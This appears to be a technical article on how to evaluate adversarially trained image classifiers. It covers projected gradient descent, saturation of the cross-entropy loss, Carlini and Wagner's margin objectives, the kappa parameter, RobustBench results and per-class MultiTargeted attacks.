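# Choosing target classes and margin losses when attacking adversarially trained classifiers

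## What an attack on an adversarially trained classifier has to solve

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a machine-learning model answer wrongly. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. A change too small for most people to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Researchers described this effect in 2013 and have since proposed many defences, most of which failed against more careful attacks. Adversarial training, which trains the network on altered pictures from the start, is one of the few that have lasted.

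Evaluators measure the robustness of an adversarially trained classifier by attacking it. An attack searches the permitted changes to a picture for one that causes a misclassification. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists, because the attack may have searched in the wrong direction.

### Logits, probabilities and the loss

For each of its $K$ classes the network produces a raw score, the logit. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $y$ for the true class. The network's answer is whichever class has the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

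$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The usual training objective, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true class:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Training lowers this number. An attacker holds the network fixed, changes the picture instead, and tries to raise it.

The attack must also stay within a limit on how much it changes the image. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the standard definition of an adversarial example as a valid image that lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original and that the network puts in a class other than the true one. This $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Most work on adversarially trained models measures distance in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest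 change to any single pixel value. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in either direction.

The evaluator wants to know whether any permitted change to a picture makes the network answer wrongly. The 0-1 loss expresses this as a function of the picture, equal to 1 where the answer is wrong and 0 where it is right. Gradient methods can't maximise this function because it is flat on both sides of the decision boundary and jumps at the boundary itself, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attackers therefore maximise a surrogate loss, a differentiable function that tends to be high where the 0-1 loss is 1. Cross-entropy was the obvious candidate, since the training code already computes it.

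Cross-entropy is only loosely related to whether the network misclassifies an input. With ten classes, if the true class has probability 0.40 and the other nine share the rest equally, the network is right and the cross-entropy is about 0.92. If the true class has probability 0.45 and another class has 0.50, the network is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only about 0.80. The network is certainly right when the loss is below 0.69 (true-class probability above one half) and certainly wrong when it is above 2.30 (probability below one tenth). Between those values, the loss alone does not determine whether the network is right, and a search can raise the loss while moving away from a misclassification.

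### Projected gradient descent

The most common method for this search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which performs gradient ascent despite its name. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it runs as follows.

1. Start at a random point in the permitted region, by adding to each pixel value a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate loss with respect to the picture. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.
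3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project back into the budget: clip any pixel value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original, and clip to the valid range.
5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times, and stop early if the network misclassifies the picture.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $L$ for the surrogate loss:

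$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\right)$$

The step uses the sign of the gradient because of the choice of norm. Over a short distance the loss is roughly linear, so a move $d$ changes it by the sum of $g_i d_i$, where $g$ is the gradient. If no $d_i$ may exceed $\alpha$ in size, the best move sets each one to $+\alpha$ or $-\alpha$ to match the sign of $g_i$. The length of the gradient therefore doesn't affect the step, as long as its entries are not exactly zero. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single such step of size $\epsilon$ from the original picture.

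A restart repeats the whole procedure from a new random point. The attack succeeds on a picture if any restart does, so adding restarts can't lower the success rate, but compute grows in proportion to their number. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) describe a general version of the algorithm in which the surrogate loss may change between restarts. They also warn against relying on default settings, because the common recipe of signed steps, cross-entropy and a fixed $\alpha$ of about $\epsilon/10$ was sub-optimal on every dataset and model they had tested over the previous year. They would start with Adam, an adaptive optimiser, and a step size that shrinks during the run, then tune these settings for each model.

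### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

PGD owes its central place to a paper on defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote robust training as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\delta$ for the change to the picture and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of permitted changes. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked pictures instead of the clean ones. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each picture in a batch, then updates the weights on the results. Under Danskin's theorem, for smooth functions, descending along the gradient taken at the worst-case picture lowers the nested objective. The theorem's conditions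 do not quite hold for these networks, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the training loss on attacked pictures fall steadily.

The strength of the inner attack, the one used during training, matters. Networks trained with large single-step FGSM changes overfitted to that narrow set of pictures and had no robustness against PGD. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the inner attack took 7 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. Seven such steps can move a pixel value by 14 levels, which is most of the 16-level width of the allowed range.

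Robustness of this kind reduces accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with conventionally trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images.

This kind of training fits the model's weights to withstand cross-entropy PGD, so an evaluator who uses cross-entropy PGD is testing the model with the same attack it was trained to resist.

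### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. Anyone can confirm an adversarial example by running the network on it once, but when an attack finds none, the picture counts as robust whether or not an adversarial example exists. The measured robust accuracy is therefore at or above the true figure for the pictures tested, and the weaker the attack, the better the defence looks. Gowal and colleagues warn of "a false sense of security".

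The measured accuracy of the same defended network can vary with the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, but its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD from one random start and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts.

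Madry and colleagues had reason to think that PGD was close to the best a gradient-based attack could do. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five example images, and the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find significantly better maxima, though isolated ones might exist. But the loss they measured was cross-entropy, and a mid-range cross-entropy value doesn't determine whether the network misclassifies the image. The experiment therefore left open whether maximizing a different function would find misclassified images that this search missed. Two years later, Gowal and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the group's public-challenge CIFAR-10 network to 44.03%, using runs that each targeted one wrong class.

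Stronger attacks typically lower the robust accuracy of carefully adversarially trained models by a point or two, but other defences have lost far more. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 models from 35 papers with AutoAttack, their ensemble of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models.

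### RobustBench and its current leaders

That retest grew into RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020. The accompanying paper, *RobustBench* (2020), drew on more than 120 evaluations with AutoAttack, along with attacks that outside researchers had adapted to particular defences. An early copy of the site, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists a defence from a 2019 computer-vision conference at 0.28% robust accuracy and one from a leading 2020 machine-learning conference at 0.26%, although both have clean accuracy near or above 90%.

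According to the project documentation reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, the maintainers accept a defence only if the network in general has non-zero gradients with respect to its input, always gives the same output for the same input, and doesn't run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without removing the adversarial examples. For each model, the maintainers want the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced, so a stronger outside attack can replace the AutoAttack figure.

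The usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class sibling CIFAR-100, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. The tables in the documentation, in a copy from early 2026, have these leaders:

| Dataset | Budget | Leading architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.10% |
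| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% | 59.56% |

These figures still appear to be current in late 2026. Bunzel, writing in July, counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, the newest from 2024. He names a different leader, MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, at 75.28%, but the documentation puts that model second at 73.10%. Bunzel probably used the AutoAttack result, while RobustBench lists the lower figure from a stronger attack. If so, a better search alone lowered the model's measured robust accuracy by 2.18 points and moved it from first place to second.

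The margins at the top of the leaderboard are thin enough for this to matter. On ImageNet, first and second place are 0.12 percentage points apart, or six images in a test set of 5,000, the size used in RobustBench's sample command for that dataset. Other research also relies on the ranking. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) took 17 of its classifiers from the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet entries.

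### The goal of an attack and its procedure

An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer counts as a success, but its search may still aim at a single class at a time. For example, RobustBench headed its early tables "Untargeted, AutoAttack", although part of AutoAttack consists of runs that each push towards one chosen wrong class.

A classifier with $K$ classes gets an input of class $y$ wrong exactly when some wrong class $t$ has $z_t > z_y$ (ties aside). The evaluator can therefore test each of the $K-1$ wrong classes separately, and the attack succeeds if any of them ends up with a higher logit than the true class. If a run tries to raise the "dog" logit above the "cat" logit on a picture of a cat and the network answers "deer", the run has missed its target but the attack has still succeeded. Gowal and colleagues accordingly call their method untargeted, although it picks a new target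 class on each restart. An attacker with a targeted goal, who needs the answer "dog" and nothing else, faces a harder task. Robust accuracy against that attacker will be higher, so the two kinds of figure do not belong in the same column of a results table.

Comparisons within the untargeted goal also need care, because aiming at classes one by one takes more computation. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, tested 29 of the top RobustBench models with both procedures. They used 100 steps for an untargeted run and 100 steps for each of nine targets in a targeted one, which is nine times the work. If the targeted runs do better, some of their advantage could come from the extra steps.

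Apart from computing time, the main choices in designing an attack are which function to maximise and which wrong class to approach. The function can be cross-entropy or something tied more closely to the decision, such as the logit margin (the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit). The designer can leave the wrong class to the gradient or fix it in advance for each run. Trying every wrong class takes 9 runs per image on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet, so on the larger datasets the designer has to choose a few classes to try.

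## 2016 to 2018: replacing cross-entropy with a margin between logits

PGD maximizes whatever loss the evaluator chooses, so with a poor loss it can fail to find an adversarial example however many steps it takes. Early work on this problem focused on cross-entropy, whose gradient becomes very small when the network is confident in the correct class.

### The gradient of cross-entropy

Cross-entropy has two parts, $-z_y$ and the logarithm of the summed exponentials. The gradient of the second part is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by probability:

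$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \nabla_x z_j$$

The true class appears twice, with a total coefficient of $-(1-p_y)$. Since the probabilities sum to 1, $1-p_y$ equals the sum of the wrong-class probabilities. Sharing that coefficient out among the wrong classes gives

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left( \nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y \right)$$

Each bracket is the direction that most quickly raises the logit of class $i$ relative to the true class's logit. The cross-entropy gradient is the sum of these $K-1$ directions, each weighted by the probability of its class.

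The weights in the blend add up to $1-p_y$, so the gradient can be no longer than $1-p_y$ times the longest bracket. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, the weights total 0.1. At 0.999999, they total one millionth. Researchers call this shrinkage saturation. It is most severe at the start of an attack on a picture that the network classifies confidently and correctly.

Blending the wrong classes also affects the direction of the search. Suppose a three-class network produces the logits (3, 1, 0.9) and the first class is the true one. The probabilities are about 0.795, 0.108 and 0.097, so slightly more than half of the gradient's weight goes to the second class and the rest to the third. At any pixel where the gradients of the two logit differences (each wrong class minus the true class) have opposite signs, they largely cancel, and the step there does little to move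 the input towards either class.

### Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic

In exact arithmetic, a short gradient would not harm PGD, since signed steps ignore its length. But most networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which has limited precision and range. The next number above 1 is $1 + 2^{-23}$, about 1.00000012. The smallest positive number is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, and results much below that become zero.

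Suppose a three-class network has logits (20, 2, 0), where the first class is again the true one. Software normally subtracts the largest logit before taking exponentials, which prevents overflow and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The exponentials are then 1, $e^{-18} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ and $e^{-20} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-9}$. Their sum is about 1.000000017, which rounds to 1, so the computed $p_y$ is exactly 1. The two wrong-class probabilities remain nonzero because floating-point numbers are much closer together near zero.

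The table gives the coefficients that the computer then applies to the three logit gradients.

| Logits | True class, exact | True class, computed | Second class, computed | Third class, computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 2, 0) | $-1.7 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 | $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| (120, 2, 0) | $-6.4 \times 10^{-52}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With logits (20, 2, 0), the computed gradient can point the wrong way because it includes the terms for raising the wrong-class logits but not the term for lowering the true one. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the second logit at rate 1 and the true logit at rate 3, and does not affect the third. Brightening it widens the true class's lead, so the exact gradient has a negative entry for that pixel. But the computed entry is positive, so a signed step brightens the pixel.

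With logits (120, 2, 0), every entry of the cross-entropy gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point. Croce and Hein describe this failure in an appendix. With a single competing class, the true-class coefficient becomes zero once the gap between the logits passes about 17, and the competitor's becomes zero at about 104.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks in voting, recorded zero gradients during 20-step PGD runs. An experiment traced these zeros, which appeared at the final softmax layer, to low-precision arithmetic.

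### How defensive distillation hid its adversarial examples

Defensive distillation, a well-known defence, produces very large logits as a side effect. It trains two networks of the same architecture in sequence. The first trains with its logits divided by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. Its output probabilities become the labels for the second network, which trains with the same division. At test time the defender drops the division. The second network has learned to produce logits that give confident answers even after division by $T$, so the logits entering the softmax are now roughly $T$ times larger than usual.

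Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured the effect. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at $T = 100$. In most cases the wrong-class probabilities and the gradient rounded to zero. The defence had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the adversarial examples were still there. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks found one for every picture they tried. For a randomly chosen target class, the average distance from the original picture was 2.2 on MNIST, against 1.76 for the undistilled network, and 0.60 against 0.33 on CIFAR-10. (They measured distance in the $\ell_2$ norm, the ordinary straight-line distance between two pictures.)

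They also tested this diagnosis by dividing the logits by $T$ again before computing the loss, which should repair the older attacks if rounding was the problem. This repaired L-BFGS, an attack built on a classical optimiser, but FGSM still failed on the distilled networks. They wrote, "We are unable to explain this phenomenon". So vanishing gradients explain much, but not all, of the defence's apparent success.

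### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

Where PGD looks for any misclassification within a fixed budget, Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that makes the network answer with a chosen class $t$. Gradient methods cannot handle the condition "the network answers $t$" directly. They therefore replaced it with an objective $f$ intended to be zero or negative exactly when the condition holds, and solved

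$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\| + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{with } x+\delta \text{ a valid image}$$

The constant $c$ sets the weight of $f$ relative to distortion. If $c$ is too small, the best solution is to leave the picture unchanged. If it is too large, the search takes the easiest route to class $t$ and does little to limit the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search to look for the smallest $c$ that works. Each round ran 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser, for a total of 200,000 gradient steps for one picture and one target. PGD evaluations typically take a few dozen to a few hundred steps per run.

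They compared seven objectives on 1,000 random MNIST instances, using a conventionally trained network. They tried three methods for keeping pixel values valid, and the table gives the results for one of them. The notation $(a)^+$ means the larger of $a$ and 0, and softplus, $\log(1+e^a)$, is a smooth version of the same function.

| Objective | Formula | Mean distortion, random target | Success, random target | Success, hardest target |
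|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | cross-entropy, shifted by a constant | 4.35 | 100% | 100% |
| $f_2$ | $(\max_{i \neq t} p_i - p_t)^+$ | 3.22 | 44% | 18% |
| $f_3$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(\max_{i \neq t} p_i - p_t) - \log 2$ | 3.47 | 44% | 17% |
| $f_4$ | $(0.5 - p_t)^+$ | 4.03 | 55% | 24% |
| $f_5$ | $-\log(2p_t)$ | 3.58 | 100% | 100% |
| $f_6$ | $(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t)^+$ | 3.47 | 100% | 100% |
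| $f_7$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t) - \log 2$ | 3.53 | 100% | 100% |

The paper's formulas for $f_1$ and $f_5$ appear to contain misprints. As printed, minimising $f_1$ would push the network's prediction away from class $t$, and $f_5$ takes the logarithm of a negative number. The table describes $f_1$ in words and gives a version of $f_5$ that makes sense.

Carlini and Wagner's figures do not support their ranking of cross-entropy as the worst objective. They reported a factor of three in quality between the best objective and the worst, but cross-entropy succeeded every time, and its adversarial examples were between 18% and 34% further from the original than those of $f_6$, depending on the method and the target. The objectives $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$, which use probabilities without a logarithm, failed on about half of the random targets and on most of the hardest ones.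 Their mean distortions look acceptable only because the means exclude failed attempts. The full results do show a factor of three between $f_4$ (6.52) and $f_6$ (2.18), on the easiest targets with another of the methods.

The attack losses $f_2$ and $f_6$ are identical except that $f_2$ uses probabilities and $f_6$ uses logits. Switching to logits raises the success rate on random targets from 44% to 100%. The same change from $f_3$ to $f_7$ has the same effect.

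Carlini and Wagner's explanation concerns the constant $c$. They found that the target's logit rose almost linearly along a straight line from each original image to its adversarial example. Its probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary. The search starts only if $c$ exceeds one divided by the gradient of $f$ at the original image. The average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at that point and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, roughly half a million times larger. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, and the search becomes greedy. For $f_4$, the average constant was $10^6$. A logit changes at a nearly steady rate along the path, so a single value of $c$ can work throughout.

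They applied this argument to $f_1$ as well as $f_4$, but it fits cross-entropy only when the loss is for the true class, in which case the loss saturates at the original picture. Cross-entropy for a target class, $-\log p_t$, doesn't saturate there because the weights in its gradient total $1-p_t$, which is close to 1 when $p_t$ is small. The logarithm undoes the exponential in the softmax, which probably explains why $f_5$ did so well.

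The explanation barely applies to attacks with a fixed budget, such as PGD, because PGD has no constant $c$ to balance and its signed steps discard the length of the gradient. In these attacks, cross-entropy can fail because of rounding or because its gradient mixes directions toward different classes.

### The logit margin loss

Carlini and Wagner built their attack on $f_6$, with one change. Where $f_6$ stops at zero, the final version continues down to an adjustable floor:

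$$f(x') = \max\left( \max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t, \; -\kappa \right)$$

The attacker minimises this function. Its first part is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, so it is negative when the target's logit is the largest. The loss stops falling once the target's logit exceeds every other logit by the confidence parameter $\kappa$ (kappa).

For an untargeted run the attacker compares the true class with the strongest wrong class instead. Written as a function to maximise, like the surrogate losses for PGD, the loss is

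$$L(x') = \min\left( \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y, \; \kappa \right)$$

The first part is the logit margin loss. It is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the picture (ties aside), whereas a mid-range cross-entropy value can occur with either a correct or an incorrect prediction. Some authors reverse the sign and minimise the loss. *Strength in Numbers* (2018), for example, defines it as the true-class logit minus the highest other logit, without $\kappa$. The defence in that paper averages the softmax outputs of several networks, which could have hidden the gradient from an ordinary attack, so the paper also reports tests that run PGD directly on the logits, with the number of steps doubled until accuracy stopped falling.

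Let $j$ be the wrong class with the highest logit. The gradient of the untargeted loss has only two possible forms:

$$\nabla_x L = \begin{cases} \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y & \text{if the margin is below } \kappa \\ 0 & \text{if the margin is above } \kappa \end{cases}$$

Before misclassification the margin is negative, and the gradient pushes class $j$ up and the true class down with coefficients of $+1$ and $-1$, however confident the network is. For the logits (120, 2, 0) the margin is $-118$ and the coefficients are $(-1, 1, 0)$, whereas cross-entropy gave three zeros. When the margin is between 0 and $\kappa$, the network already misclassifies the picture, but the gradient keeps the same form and the attack continues to widen the wrong class's lead. Above $\kappa$ the loss is flat, so a signed step leaves the picture unchanged.

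The targeted form goes through the same stages, except that the strongest other class may not be the true one. If an attack on a picture of a cat targets "dog" and the "deer" logit overtakes "cat" first, the loss starts to lower the "deer" logit and may undo a misclassification that already counted as a success. Stopping at the first misclassification prevents this.

The difference from cross-entropy is easiest to see with three classes, where class 2 is the stronger of the two wrong ones. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, sort the classes by logit and regroup the cross-entropy gradient. With three classes their result reduces to

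$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (1-p_y)\,\nabla_x (z_2 - z_y) + p_3\,\nabla_x (z_3 - z_2)$$

The first term is the gradient of the logit margin, multiplied by $1-p_y$. The second is a correction towards the weaker wrong class. Dividing both terms by $1-p_y$ changes no signs, so in exact arithmetic cross-entropy and the margin loss give different signed steps only where the correction is large enough to reverse a sign. With logits (20, 2, 0), the third class has 12% of the wrong-class probability and the correction is small. With logits (3, 1, 0.9), the third class has nearly half of that probability.

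In that last case, the margin loss pushes the input only toward the second class, although the third is only 0.1 behind. This helps if the attack can reach the second class within the budget, but hurts if it can reach only the third. The leading wrong class can also change from one step to the next, so a run may alternate between two wrong classes. Yu and colleagues list ignoring the other logits as a possible weakness of the loss.

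Carlini and Wagner regarded an untargeted attack, which leaves the choice of target class to the gradient, as a faster but often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class and keeping the closest result. To report results for the easiest target, they attacked every wrong class, except on ImageNet, where they sampled 100 of the 1,000 classes to save time.

Multiplying every logit by a constant multiplies the margin by the same constant. This doesn't affect signed steps, but it changes the degree of confidence that a fixed value of $\kappa$ represents. Croce and Hein removed the margin's dependence on scale in 2020 with their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss.

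### What kappa does

In a smallest-perturbation attack, a higher $\kappa$ produces a more confident misclassification but requires a larger change to the image. With $\kappa = 0$, which Carlini and Wagner used for their main results, the loss doesn't reward going beyond the decision boundary, so the adversarial example sits just across it. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that a slight further change may then restore the correct classification. With a higher $\kappa$, the search continues until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least $\kappa$.

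Carlini and Wagner wanted confident examples because these are more likely to transfer (to fool a network other than the one they were made on). They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, made adversarial examples on one and tried them on the other. The transfer rate rose steadily as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 20 and then levelled off close to 100%. When the second network was defensively distilled, the rate reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$. This gave them another way to break the defence, without using gradients from the distilled network.

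However, examples made with a high $\kappa$ can be easy to detect. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) made 1,000 examples with $\kappa = 40$ against ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier. The network's confidence in the wrong class reached 100% within a few steps and stayed there while the winning logit kept rising. The softmax's limited precision hid this rise, just as it can hide changes in the logits before an attack succeeds. The winning logit eventually exceeded any value that genuine images produce, so a simple threshold on it could detect the adversarial examples.

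In a fixed-budget attack, $\kappa$ only determines when the attack stops increasing the margin. Every perturbation within the budget is equally acceptable, so there is no need to minimize distortion, and an attack counts as successful as soon as the network misclassifies the image. Until the margin reaches $\kappa$, the gradient does not depend on it. Two PGD runs that differ only in their non-negative value of $\kappa$ therefore follow the same path up to the first misclassification. A higher value can't turn a failed run into a successful one, but it can provide a little slack if, for instance, the attacker later rounds the pixel values to whole brightness levels, which may undo a misclassification that only just crossed the boundary.

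The margin loss avoids saturation because it uses logits, not because of $\kappa$. The objective $f_6$, which has no adjustable $\kappa$, succeeded every time, while the same margin computed on probabilities often failed. Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation with $\kappa$ set to zero. Adding $\kappa$ to the probability margin would leave its gradient just as flat at the original image.

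### The margin loss on adversarially trained networks

Distilled networks were an extreme case. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with the margin loss on their adversarially trained networks. On MNIST, accuracy was 94.0% under the standard version of the attack and 93.9% with $\kappa = 50$, so the parameter made almost no difference. Both versions were slightly weaker than cross-entropy PGD with the same 40 steps. On CIFAR-10 the margin loss was again slightly weaker, even with 30 steps against 20 for cross-entropy.

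The group also invited outsiders to attack its networks and published the results on two leaderboards, which include baseline runs comparing the two losses at equal numbers of steps. *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists the MNIST baselines, and *cifar10 challenge* (2017) lists the CIFAR-10 ones. The table shows them beside the figures from the original paper; lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

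| Network and attack | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original paper, 40 steps | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| MNIST, leaderboard, 100 steps | 92.52% | 93.04% |
| MNIST, leaderboard, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% | 89.71% |
| CIFAR-10, original paper, 20 steps (margin loss: 30) | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| CIFAR-10, leaderboard, 20 steps | 47.04% | 47.76% |
| CIFAR-10, leaderboard, FGSM (one step) | 55.55% | 54.92% |

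Cross-entropy did better in every multi-step comparison, though never by more than a percentage point. After 50 restarts, the difference on MNIST was nine images out of 10,000. If saturation had seriously weakened the cross-entropy attack on these networks, the margin loss should have done clearly better. Two networks are too few to establish whether saturation explains failed attacks on robust models, and some researchers reopened the question between 2023 and 2025 by returning to margins between probabilities.

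The margin loss had more of an advantage on later networks. Yu and colleagues ran 100-step PGD with both losses on 15 defended CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255. The margin loss produced lower accuracy on 12 of them, by 0.8 to 2.7 points on 11 of those 12. Cross-entropy was stronger on the other three models, by up to one point. The margin loss was weaker on all five MNIST models, by 0.09 to 0.24 points, consistent with what Mądry and colleagues had found.

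The twelfth improvement was much larger. On a defence called neural level sets, cross-entropy PGD left accuracy at 79.12%, close to the clean accuracy of 81.30%, while the margin loss reduced it to 40.07%. An evaluator using only cross-entropy would have reported nearly twice the true robustness. This is a good reason to include a logit-based loss in any evaluation, even though on most adversarially trained models it lowers accuracy by only a point or two more than cross-entropy does, and sometimes by a point less.

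The choice of target class may also have mattered. In the original MNIST experiments, Mądry and colleagues listed another 40-step attack, labelled "Targeted", which reduced accuracy to 92.7%, lower than with either untargeted loss. In May 2018 Samarth Gupta submitted an attack to the MNIST leaderboard that combined the difference between two logits with an "optimally chosen target label". It reduced accuracy to 88.85%, compared with 89.71% for the margin loss with 50 restarts. The leaderboard does not give the number of steps Gupta's attack used, so extra computation may account for part of the gain.

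## 2019: one run per wrong class

By early 2019 there were several hints that an attack aimed at a chosen class could succeed where an untargeted one failed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) noted in their guide for evaluators, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, that untargeted attacks are easier in theory, but targeting each wrong class sometimes works better in practice. Many untargeted attacks lower the network's confidence in the correct class, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another. These objectives are not exact opposites, so they advised trying both.

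Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind gave a different explanation later that year. An untargeted run raises the score of whichever wrong class scores highest near its starting point. That class may be unable to overtake the true class within the budget, even when another class that started further behind could have. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss doesn't solve this, because the margin loss always uses the highest-scoring wrong class. In their experience, the two losses did about equally well on most models.

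### A three-class example

Gowal and colleagues illustrated the problem with a linear classifier that has a single input value and three classes. They drew it as a graph, and the numbers here are chosen to reproduce its behaviour. Let $\delta$ be the change to the input, with a budget of 1 in either direction, and let the two wrong classes compare with the true class as follows:

$$z_1 - z_y = -1 + 0.5\,\delta, \qquad z_2 - z_y = -1 - 1.5\,\delta$$

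| $\delta$ | $z_1 - z_y$ | $z_2 - z_y$ | Logit margin (the larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | $-1.5$ | $0.5$ | $0.5$ |
| $-0.5$ | $-1.25$ | $-0.25$ | $-0.25$ |
| $0$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| $0.5$ | $-0.75$ | $-1.75$ | $-0.75$ |
| $1$ | $-0.5$ | $-2.5$ | $-0.5$ |

The margin rises in both directions from $\delta = 0$, but it becomes positive only on the left. A run that starts to the right of zero follows class 1 to the edge of the budget, where class 1 trails by 0.5. More steps can't help, because the margin is already at its highest on that side. A run that starts to the left of zero follows class 2 and succeeds. Each run therefore has a 50% chance of success, and at least one of two restarts succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$.

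Now suppose the attacker uses the same two runs to target one class each. The run for class 1 cannot succeed. The run for class 2 maximises $z_2 - z_y$, which slopes the same way everywhere, so it reaches $\delta = -1$ from any start and the attack always succeeds.

In the harder version, class 2 starts far behind but rises steeply as $\delta$ decreases, for instance with $z_2 - z_y = -6 - 6.33\,\delta$. It overtakes class 1 only where $\delta$ is below about $-0.73$, which covers 13.4% of the possible starting points. One run per class still always succeeds, while two restarts succeed 25% of the time and ten succeed 76%.

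Cross-entropy does better than the margin loss on these numbers. Its gradient combines both wrong classes, so the steeper slope of class 2 has some influence even where class 1 leads. The result still depends on the starting point, and two cross-entropy restarts would succeed about 95% of the time in the first version and 54% in the second.

### The MultiTargeted algorithm

Gowal and colleagues called their method MultiTargeted. It is ordinary PGD with a surrogate loss that names a class:

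$$L_t(x') = z_t - z_y$$

1. List the wrong classes.
2. For each one in turn, start at a random point within the budget and run PGD on $L_t$, keeping $t$ fixed for the whole run.
3. After every step, check whether the network gives any wrong answer, and stop if it does.
4. If compute allows, go through the list again from new random points.

The gradient of $L_t$ is $\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y$ at every step, so softmax saturation cannot shrink it, and it cannot switch between target classes. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's targeted loss, $L_t$ depends only on the logits of $t$ and $y$, so it doesn't penalise a third class that has overtaken the true class.

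With many classes the evaluator can shorten the list to the $T$ wrong classes that have the highest logits on the original picture.

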